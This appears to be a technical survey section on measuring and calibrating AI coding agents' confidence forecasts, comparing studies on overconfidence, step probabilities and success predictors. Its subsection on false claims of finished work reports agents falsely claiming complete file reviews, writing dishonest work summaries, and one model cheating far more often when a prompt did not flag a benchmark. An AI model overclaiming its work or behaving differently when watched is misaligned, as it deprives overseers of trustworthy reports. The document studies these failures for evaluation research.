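| After the last step | List every way this patch could fail. Then give the chance that it passes all the hidden tests. | The patch is right |

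Each question names its event, because "How confident are you?" could just as well refer to the last edit.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared all four kinds of question on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model attempted the tasks, and a separate reviewer built on the same model gave the forecasts. The reviewer could read the code but not change it. It saw only the task and the code before the work began, the run so far as well during the work, and the finished patch afterwards.

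| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every mean forecast was too high except Claude's after 75% of the steps, which was 10 points too low. Faulty tests explain little of the overconfidence. If the error rates Datacurve reported for SWE-bench Pro's tests apply here, the corrected success rates are 39%, 20% and 27%.

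The forecasts were also poor at telling successes from failures. This table gives the AUROC, with the 95% intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report:

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

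All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it. This is surprising, because a model reviewing a finished patch only has to judge that patch, while a model forecasting a fresh run has to allow for luck. But the evidence is weak, because the intervals overlap almost completely, and if the timing made no difference, all three models would still do better before the work about one time in eight.

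Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

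The reviewers' forecasts fell midway through 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The fall was about as large in successful runs as in failed ones, and for Claude it was larger (46 points versus 38). A tester who stopped every run whose forecast fell would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 after a quarter of the steps to 0.64 at the halfway point.

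The falling forecasts still improved calibration. GPT's ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of these checks because its average forecast moved closer to its success rate. Its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

In the bug-finding version, the reviewer had to look for edge cases, gaps and possible failures before giving its forecast. Compared with asking the ordinary question after the work, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one task, a one-line patch that added a field to a search failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer had given it 25%, having found that later code would leave the field out of the results.

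A question like this can reduce overconfidence by helping the reviewer find real faults or by making the reviewer more pessimistic about every patch. An invented example shows the difference. A reviewer rates 100 patches, 40 of which are right. It gives 0.9 to 24 of the right patches and 30 of the wrong ones, and 0.7 to the rest. The last column shows the Brier score after the tester replaces each forecast with the actual success rate of the patches given that forecast.

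| Effect of asking for bugs | Signed gap | AUROC | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.41 | 0.55 | 0.238 |
| Every forecast falls by 0.2 | +0.21 | 0.55 | 0.238 |
| Twenty wrong patches fall from 0.9 to 0.3 | +0.29 | 0.78 | 0.175 |

Lowering every forecast halves the signed gap, but recalibration could achieve the same improvement. Finding faults in 20 patches leaves a larger gap than lowering every forecast does, but the forecasts are much better once the tester recalibrates them.

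Kaddour and colleagues made this comparison with their own data. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones (p = 0.70), which is a uniform shift. They also recalibrated GPT's ordinary forecasts with Platt scaling, which uses labelled outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve from forecasts to probabilities. This cut the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from asking for bugs. However, forecasts with an AUROC of 0.58 contain so little information that recalibration should move nearly all of them close to 35%, which makes the low ECE less impressive.

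For the other two models, the forecasts fell more on bad patches than on good ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that looking for bugs gives these reviewers new information, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

Always forecasting the model's actual success rate would have earned a better Brier score than any of these reviewers did. That forecast would have scored 0.23 for GPT, compared with 0.31 for the bug-finding reviewer, 0.17 compared with 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 compared with 0.26 for Claude. A tester with labelled runs should therefore recalibrate the forecasts from whichever question she uses, and ask for bugs only if that improves the ranking of runs. Without labels, asking for bugs is a reasonable way to reduce overconfidence, but the forecasts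 will probably still be too high.

### Who should give the forecast

A reviewer might overrate patches from its own model. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Some of that difference may be justified, since GPT solved more tasks. But Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%, so this bias can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

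Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. When the reviewers looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

A tester can also combine the agent's forecasts from before and after the task. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but made its ECE slightly worse. With only 100 tasks, the improvement in ranking could easily be due to chance.

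Barkan and colleagues instead asked the working agent itself for its chance of success after every tool call. They used SWE-bench Verified to test five OpenAI models and five Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, which did worst on the tasks, became substantially less overconfident.

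Confidence rose in the Sonnet models but fell in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh reviewer read another agent's unfinished work and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. In the other study, the agent reported on its own progress and got no such hint. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

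The best time to ask also varied between models. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, so their AUROC rose during the first steps. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. For several of them, it rose much higher again when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on their submitted answer. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at forecasting than those that didn't.

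### Forecasts that don't respond to a long run

Lin and colleagues tracked the signed gap of the agents' own forecasts through each run. They used HotpotQA, with a limit of six steps per run, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model and task | Success rate | Signed gap early in the run | Signed gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.17 (step 1) | +0.32 (step 6) |
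| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 (steps 1–10) | +0.42 (steps 41–50) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 (steps 1–10) | +0.83 (steps 41–50) |

The gap grew in all four cases. The two Qwen models began underconfident and ended overconfident, while Gemini and Llama were overconfident throughout. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts and has an interval of 0.33 to 0.84. Gemini is the only recent frontier model in the table, and Lin and colleagues tested it only on the short task.

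The drift can occur without an agent becoming more confident. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that its average forecast hardly changed, from 0.49 at step 1 to 0.45 at step 6, but the set of remaining runs did. Two-thirds of the runs ended after exactly three steps, and 77% of those succeeded. Only 15 runs reached step 6, and 13% of them succeeded. The agent's mistake was not treating a long run as a sign of likely failure.

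Kaddour and colleagues avoided this effect by asking at fixed fractions of each run's length, so every average covered the same 100 tasks. That makes the averages easier to compare, but a tester can't use the same schedule on a live run because she doesn't yet know how long it will be.

Llama's forecasts rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to more than 83% in the last ten. Pooled over all steps, they had an AUROC of 0.29, so a forecast from a failed run was usually higher than one from a successful run. Run length probably explains much of this, because failed runs usually lasted longest and supplied 89% of all forecasts, including nearly all the high ones near the end. The step count predicted success better than either ALFWorld model's stated forecasts.

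### Whether experience of failure helps

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models lower their expectations after repeated failure, as people usually do. They first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before writing any code. They turned off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest to the strongest Claude model, but showed no such trend among the GPT and Llama models.

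They then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one of these Python tasks. The model could decline a contract, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average $0.50 per contract offered. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation.

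After eight contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only a little, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and made about zero profit. The successful models improved mostly by becoming more cautious, since their AUROC barely improved.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated forecasts, allowing for some risk aversion. This suggests that the forecasts reflect something that also influences the models' choices. If so, an overconfident agent will both mislead the tester and take on tasks it should decline.

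Khaitan and colleagues also found overconfidence in a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, when they gave it open conjectures, although these were exceptionally hard problems.

### Search tools and checking tools

An agent's tools can also change its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. On factual questions the tool searched for evidence, and on mathematics problems it ran Python code. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

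| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompt to use the tool | Training with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, and less confident in them when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search engine nearly always returns results that look relevant, even if they are wrong, while a faulty program may crash or print an impossible result.

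That is plausible, but the study changed the tool and the subject together, so it can't show how using code would affect confidence on factual questions. The measure also leaves out right answers, so it doesn't show whether calibration improved overall. On MATH-500, prompting the model to use code lowered its accuracy from 63% to 49%, a larger drop than in its confidence. Its confidence in wrong answers was also still very high, at 0.87.

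For a coding agent, the result suggests letting the reviewer run its own tests instead of only reading the patch. Kaddour and colleagues gave their reviewers read-only access, so their study doesn't show how much running tests would help.

### False claims of finished work

A reviewer's forecast also depends on the information the reviewer has about the run. If the reviewer has only the agent's final report, any false claim in that report can raise the forecast.

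Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that such claims were common when they tested twelve models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared the final reports with the logs of tool calls. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, the agents covered every file in 32% of 1,140 runs.

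In 53% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't say the review was incomplete. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

Smyth and colleagues designed these tasks to be demanding, because smaller collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The rates therefore don't apply to agent work in general.

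Model developers' own figures can look very different. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's system card for those models by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs, or 74%. Both figures can be right because the tasks and definitions differ, so a low rate on one kind of work is weak evidence about another.

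Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say things it knows are false, if it considers the falsehoods fairly harmless. It also declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

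*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes solutions in which Fable 5.2's code used different numbers from the ones it reported. In one test environment, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. If its honesty about its own work changes in the same way, rates measured in obvious tests will overstate its honesty in ordinary use.

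None of these rates measures calibration. An agent can describe its work accurately and still give a 90% chance of success to patches that fail half the time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can also misdescribe the work when the task succeeds. A tester therefore needs one label for whether the task succeeded and another for whether the report is accurate. She should also give the reviewer the log of tool calls, which shows whether the agent actually opened a file or ran a test.

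## Confidence in single steps, and why it does not multiply

A forecast for a whole run doesn't show which step to check, so a tester also needs a confidence for each action. These confidences can't simply be multiplied to get the chance that the run succeeds. The easiest action to score is a single tool call. Many requests have only one right call, such as a weather lookup for a given city and date, so the tester can compare the agent's call with a reference, as she would with a multiple-choice answer.

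### A single tool call

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes two ways to estimate confidence in a tool call from the internal layers a model uses to compute each token. The first, MICE, uses the logit lens, which turns the values at an intermediate layer into the text the model would write if it stopped there. MICE makes such a draft at every layer and measures how similar each one is to the final call. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually deserves more trust than one that appears suddenly in the last layer. A small classifier, trained on 1,500 labelled calls, uses these similarities and the call's own probability to estimate the chance that the call is right. The second, ACUTE, skips the drafts and gives the classifier the layers' internal values, which avoids the computation needed to compare texts.

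A forecaster that always gives the same confidence can have a perfect ECE, and ECE also doesn't account for the harm a wrong call does. Subramani therefore proposes expected tool-calling utility, which lets the agent make a call only if its confidence is high enough for the stakes, and averages the resulting scores. If a right call scores 1, a wrong one −4 and no call 0, a call with confidence c has an expected score of c − 4(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 0.8. On the ten test answers at the start of the report, this rule accepts the four answers at 0.9, all of them right, and scores 0.4 per question. The forecaster that always says 0.6 never makes a call, so it scores 0.

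A later version of the measure, EURO, also gives credit for declining a call that would have been wrong. It runs from 0 for the worst possible decisions to 1 for perfect ones. These are averages over six models on a tool-calling dataset, with EURO also averaged over different stakes:

| Confidence | Calibration error | EURO |
|---|---|---|
| The call's own probability | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| The same, recalibrated on labelled calls | 0.02 | 0.78 |
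| ACUTE, using all layers | 0.06 | 0.88 |

Recalibration gave the lowest calibration error but less useful confidences, because it moved most of them close to the average success rate. ACUTE's advantage was smaller on multiple-choice questions (0.83 against 0.79 for its best version) and nearly vanished on summaries of scientific papers. Both methods need labelled calls and access to the model's layers, and companies rarely give that access for their best models. MICE did only about as well as recalibration on tools absent from the training data.

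### Three meanings of a right step

Few steps in the middle of a run have a reference call. The tester has to decide what makes a step right, and three reasonable labels can disagree about the same step. Here they are for the agent repairing the web shop:

| Step | Met its local goal | Did not lengthen the best remaining plan | Success is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a function under the wrong name and finds nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
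| Cleanly undoes a correct edit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overwrites the only copy of a file that the repair needs | Yes | No | No |

The local goal is the easiest to check, since a person or a language model can usually judge it from the step and its result. But meeting it is only weak evidence of whether the run will succeed, as the last row shows.

The second label requires a planner that can work out the remaining steps from any state, which nobody has for ordinary software repair. Lin and colleagues could use this label on ALFWorld because the simulated household comes with a hand-written planner. Even there, they lost 96 of the 512 runs scheduled for one model because some planner calls took more than two minutes.

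The hardest label to observe is whether success is still possible. One successful restart from the saved state proves that it is, but repeated failures can't rule it out. The label can also be too lenient, because success remains possible as long as the agent can undo its edits and has enough steps left, even if this agent is very unlikely to succeed.

### Why two calibrated steps can give the wrong product

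Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which one flip of a fair coin decides whether each of two steps meets its local goal. The run succeeds only if both steps do. The agent gives each step a confidence of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

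For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If both rates are 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, this is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.72. Depending on the correlation, the answer could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. The range widens quickly with more steps. Twenty steps that are each right 97% of the time have a product of 0.54, but the chance that all of them are right could be anything from 0.40 to 0.97.

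Multiplication does work with the right numbers. If qₜ is the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right, then

Pr(every step is right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

holds exactly, whatever the dependence. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second step succeeds 90% of the time after a successful first step, and 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72. A tester can't simply substitute the agent's step confidences for these values, because the agent may not know whether its earlier steps were right. She also has few runs from which to estimate the later values, since only runs without an earlier error count.

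The third label, whether success is still possible, removes the case in which two 50% steps never succeed together. If the first step guarantees that the second will fail, the first step already counts as wrong, and a confidence of 0.5 in it is no longer calibrated. But to predict this label, the agent has to look ahead to the end of the run, which is nearly as hard as forecasting the outcome directly.

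### Errors that the agent repairs

Multiplying the conditional probabilities that each step is correct gives the chance of a run without errors. This equals the chance of success only if every error makes the run fail and every run without errors succeeds. The first condition often doesn't hold, because agents can recover from errors. In the web shop, any product that includes writing a working first patch is at most 0.30, yet 72% of the runs succeed because agents often repair patches that fail at first.

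On ALFWorld, agents often failed even after repairing an error. Lin and colleagues defined a run's first error as the first step that lengthened the planner's remaining route to the goal. In about 60% of the affected runs, the agent later got the route back to its earlier length, but only 10% of these runs succeeded with Qwen3.5-9B and 8% with Llama-3.1-8B. The figures imply that Qwen succeeded in about 78% of its runs without an error. Some of that difference must come from harder tasks, which cause both errors and failure. Both agents gave their action an average confidence of about 0.85 at the first error, so a tester watching for low step confidence would rarely have noticed it.

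The second condition failed too. By the same figures, about 68 of Qwen's 249 failed runs contained no step that lengthened the route. The agent presumably used up its 50 steps without making progress, which isn't labeled as an error. Even multiplying perfect step probabilities would therefore have overestimated success in those runs.

### How much dependence there is in practice

Lin and colleagues also compared the product of average step success rates with the actual share of runs that were free of errors. After 20 steps of Qwen's ALFWorld runs, the product was 49%, but 62% of the runs that had lasted that long were still free of errors. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The gap at 20 steps is equivalent to lowering the success rate per step from 97.7% to 96.5%, so even slight dependence between steps matters over a long run.

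For each step, the difference between the conditional probability q and the average success rate p is

q − p = ρ√(p(1 − p))√((1 − R)/R)

where R is the share of runs without an error so far, and ρ is now the correlation between this step being right and all earlier steps having been right. The last factor is 1 when half the runs are free of errors and 3 when only a tenth are. The same correlation therefore does more damage to the product late in a run.

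Steps can be correlated simply because some tasks are harder than others. To remove this effect, the researchers compared repeated runs of the same household game. Qwen's correlation was then 0.035 when a right step was one that didn't lengthen the route, 0.18 when it was any action the environment accepts, and 0.40 when it had to make progress. For Llama, the figures were 0.02 (indistinguishable from zero), 0.27 and 0.27. Llama took a right step 96% of the time under the most lenient label, which left few errors to correlate. Because the correlation varies with the label, a study of dependence should report results for several labels.

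When steps tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying their true success rates underestimates the chance that all of them are right. Multiplying stated confidences overestimates that chance if the steps are overconfident, and this error can be much larger. For example, ten steps with a stated confidence of 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, but if each step is right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.35.

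In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues grouped unrelated questions into chains of four and counted a chain as right only if all four answers were. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four confidences. Only one of the four conditions, arithmetic problems answered in a shared conversation, showed a measurable correlation between errors (0.09). In that condition, overconfidence in the single answers raised the product by 0.468, while the effect of dependence was only 0.048. A small effect is unsurprising with unrelated questions, and agents' steps will usually be more closely linked.

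The direction of the error in step confidence also varies. On ALFWorld, Qwen's average step confidence was 22 points too low early in its runs and 31 points too low late in them, while its forecasts for the whole run went from too low to too high. Using the error in one kind of confidence to correct the other would make the other less accurate.

The running product of Qwen's step confidences still predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73, but counting the steps did as well, at 0.755. Every step with a confidence below 1 lowers the product, so on tasks where long runs usually fail, the product acts largely as a step counter. On HotpotQA, where most of Qwen2.5-32B's runs had the same length, the product had an AUROC of 0.63 and the step count 0.56, so the step confidences did seem to contain some information beyond the number of steps.

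### Weighting the important steps

Several methods replace the product with a risk score. SAUP, short for situation awareness uncertainty propagation, adds up the uncertainties u of the steps with a weight w for each:

risk = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_T u_T

The weights depend on the situation, so doubt about an important step can count for more than doubt about a routine one. *SAUP* (2024) acknowledges that the version that learns its weights needs hand-labelled examples, which are costly and may not suit complex tasks. It also acknowledges that the method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates for each step.

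Lin and colleagues describe UProp as a method based on information theory that measures how much each decision depends on things the model doesn't know, and adds up these amounts along the run. It estimates these amounts by sampling alternative decisions at each step and comparing the resulting distributions of actions. This can show where the agent's lack of knowledge affects its choices, but it requires extra sampling at every step and, like semantic entropy, misses mistakes that the agent repeats in every sample.

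Bouchard and Chauhan compared simple rules with step-weighting methods modelled on SAUP. Across the 15 combinations of models and tasks from τ²-bench, the best weighted method had a mean AUROC of 0.434, compared with 0.53 for the probability of the last action alone. Neither was very useful, which shows that weighting can't make up for a poor signal. The runs lacked the labels that SAUP's learned version needs, so this isn't a fair test of SAUP itself.

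### Finding the worst steps

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, argue that a few bad moments cause most failures, and that averaging over a run hides them. TRACER computes four warning signs:

- The agent's words were improbable, leaving out function words, numbers and highly predictable tokens.
- The agent is repeating itself.
- A tool's reply doesn't match the action in meaning.
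- The user's reply doesn't match the agent's message.

A step's risk is the largest weighted value among the signs that apply to it. The run's risk combines the average risk of its worst steps with the risk of the single worst step.

In an invented example, one run has nine steps with a risk of 0.1 each and one step with a risk of 0.9, and another run has ten steps with a risk of 0.2 each. The plain averages are 0.18 and 0.20, so the second run looks slightly riskier. If the score is instead the average of the worst step's risk and the mean risk of the two worst steps, the first run scores 0.70 and the second 0.20.

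With three models on the three parts of τ²-bench, TRACER's AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.67 and 0.81, the highest in all nine combinations. But a version that added the four signs instead of taking the largest came within 0.03 of it in eight of the nine. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from looking for repetition and mismatches, which the rival scores largely ignored. A tester could probably use a simple weighted sum.

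With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER also flagged 68% of failures on airline tasks and 97% on retail and telecom tasks within the first fifth of the run. These figures cover only failed runs, so a rule that flagged every run at its first step would score 100%. The tester also needs to know how many successful runs the same threshold would interrupt.

### Following the links between steps

RUPA, which appeared in August 2026, tries to trace how uncertainty spreads from one step to later steps that depend on it. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats the run as a network of instructions, actions and observations. Each link between the current step and a recent event has a strength that depends on how they are related: 0.95 if the step repeats an earlier action, 0.85 if it reacts to an error message, and 0.35 if it merely comes next. Links weaken by a fifth with each further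 step of distance. The method averages the uncertainty of the linked events, weighted by link strength, and adds the result to the uncertainty of the current step.

If an error message two steps ago has an uncertainty of 0.9 and the previous step has 0.1, the weights are 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.35. The weighted average is 0.63, compared with a plain average of 0.50. (The full method has further terms, including one for how far the agent has strayed from the original task.)

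RUPA had the highest average AUROC for all six models tested on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench and GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its lead over the best rival was only 0.01 to 0.05, and the best rival varied from model to model. RUPA sometimes lost on individual benchmarks, as with GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where its AUROC was 0.58 and UProp's was 0.72. For MiniMax-M2.7, using only the probability of the generated text gave an average AUROC of 0.685, against 0.718 for RUPA. Replacing RUPA's links with random ones lowered its average to 0.681, so the links help, but with random links the method is no better than text probability alone.

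The same tests cast doubt on TRACER's lead over SAUP. In TRACER's own paper, its AUROC on τ²-bench averaged 0.73, while SAUP's averaged 0.56. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, both averaged 0.66. The models and settings differed, and a method's designers usually tune it more carefully than they tune its rivals.

Ma and colleagues also used the scores to guide agents. At each decision, the agent drew several possible actions and took the one with the lowest risk. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% with random choice to 21.3%, while choosing by entropy gave 14.1%. For MiniMax-M2.7, the gain over entropy was only 3 points. Choosing actions this way only requires ranking them, and none of these risk scores is a probability.

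### Multiplying claims instead of steps

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) multiplies confidences in claims about the finished run rather than in single steps. A language model splits "the agent completed the task" into smaller claims that must all be true. For the web shop, these might be that the crash no longer occurs and that nothing else broke. The model then collects evidence for and against each claim from the record of the run, and notes what the agent never checked. In separate calls, a model estimates the probability of each claim, and the product of these probabilities is the confidence in the run.

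This avoids the problem of repaired errors, because a mistake the agent has already fixed doesn't make a claim about the final result false. The method also needs no labelled runs, token probabilities or repeated attempts, and costs $0.04 to $0.07 per run with Qwen-3.8 27B. It still assumes the claims are independent once the model has read the record.

The table compares its scores with those from asking the same Qwen model directly, averaged over runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The last column is the score for always forecasting the average success rate.

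| Tasks | ECE, direct | ECE, product | AUROC, direct | AUROC, product | Brier, product | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office software) | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The product is much better calibrated, but ranks runs no better overall. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the estimator, the product improved the ranking on all three sets of tasks, though its ECE of 0.16 to 0.24 was higher than with Qwen. With Qwen as the estimator for runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold, the ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.64 to 0.54.

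Multiplication may explain much of the better calibration. Eight claims at 0.95 each multiply to 0.66, so the method lowers confidence even when no single claim has low confidence. This would help because the confidence given in direct answers was far too high. In a test on development data, building the claims and then asking for one overall confidence gave an ECE of 0.35. Estimating each claim separately and multiplying reduced it to 0.10. King and colleagues report that the gains remain after a standard correction for overconfidence, so lower confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

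For a tester with no labelled runs, multiplying the step confidences works clearly better than asking the agent directly how confident it is in the whole task. If she already knows the agent's average success rate on similar tasks, she would get about the same Brier score as the product by forecasting that rate every time.

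## Training a predictor of success

A tester can use labelled runs to compute the agent's average success rate, and also to develop forecasts of whether a run will succeed. She can train a separate predictor on features of the run or on the agent's internal states, or reward the agent itself for honest forecasts. Either way, the forecasts will reproduce any errors in the labels.

### Features of the whole run

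*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which turns the token probabilities of a finished run into 48 numbers.

- 19 features describe how confidence changes between steps, such as its largest single drop.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how much confidence varies within a step.
- 5 describe the shape of the run, such as its number of steps and the tokens per step.

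A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. One version keeps all 48 features, and a reduced version drops those that add little.

The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with 165 runs on GAIA and 448 to 500 on each of the others. The table compares the reduced version with stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step. They corrected that average by temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted number to make all confidences more or less extreme.

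| Benchmark | ECE: stated | ECE: last step | ECE: HTC | AUROC: stated | AUROC: last step | AUROC: HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, HTC greatly improved calibration but barely improved ranking. Temperature scaling in its usual form can lower a high confidence only to 0.5, while HTC can learn that the agent nearly always fails. HTC's Brier score was 0.090, the same score that a constant forecast of 10% would get if the agent solved 10% of the questions.

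The five shape features did surprisingly well alone. On runs pooled from seven benchmarks, they had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for all 48 features. HTC never scored above 0.82 on any single benchmark, so the pooled figure probably also reflects an ability to tell easy benchmarks from hard ones.

### The agent's internal states

A model computes token probabilities last, from its hidden states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried two ways of predicting success from those hidden states.

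Latent Trajectory Dynamics measures how far the hidden state moves between points in a run, such as the end of the agent's reasoning and the end of its next action. One of its 28 features is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. The Action Representation Probe averages the hidden states from the end of each action in a run and compresses the average to 64 numbers. It leaves out the final "submit" command, which could reveal how the run ended without showing whether the work was good. Both methods use logistic regression to predict success.

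Three coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each attempted 200 tasks in the Bash command line, 1,014 in SQL and 971 in Python, once per task. These are averages over the nine combinations, with a constant forecaster for comparison:

| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, recalibrated | 0.55 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| HTC | 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.70 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
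| Action Representation Probe | 0.76 | 0.179 | 0.042 |
| Always the average success rate | 0.50 | 0.223 | 0 |

The Action Representation Probe had the best AUROC in eight of the nine combinations. Latent Trajectory Dynamics did no better on average than HTC, which doesn't need access to hidden states. The trained predictor with the lowest ECE barely distinguished success from failure.

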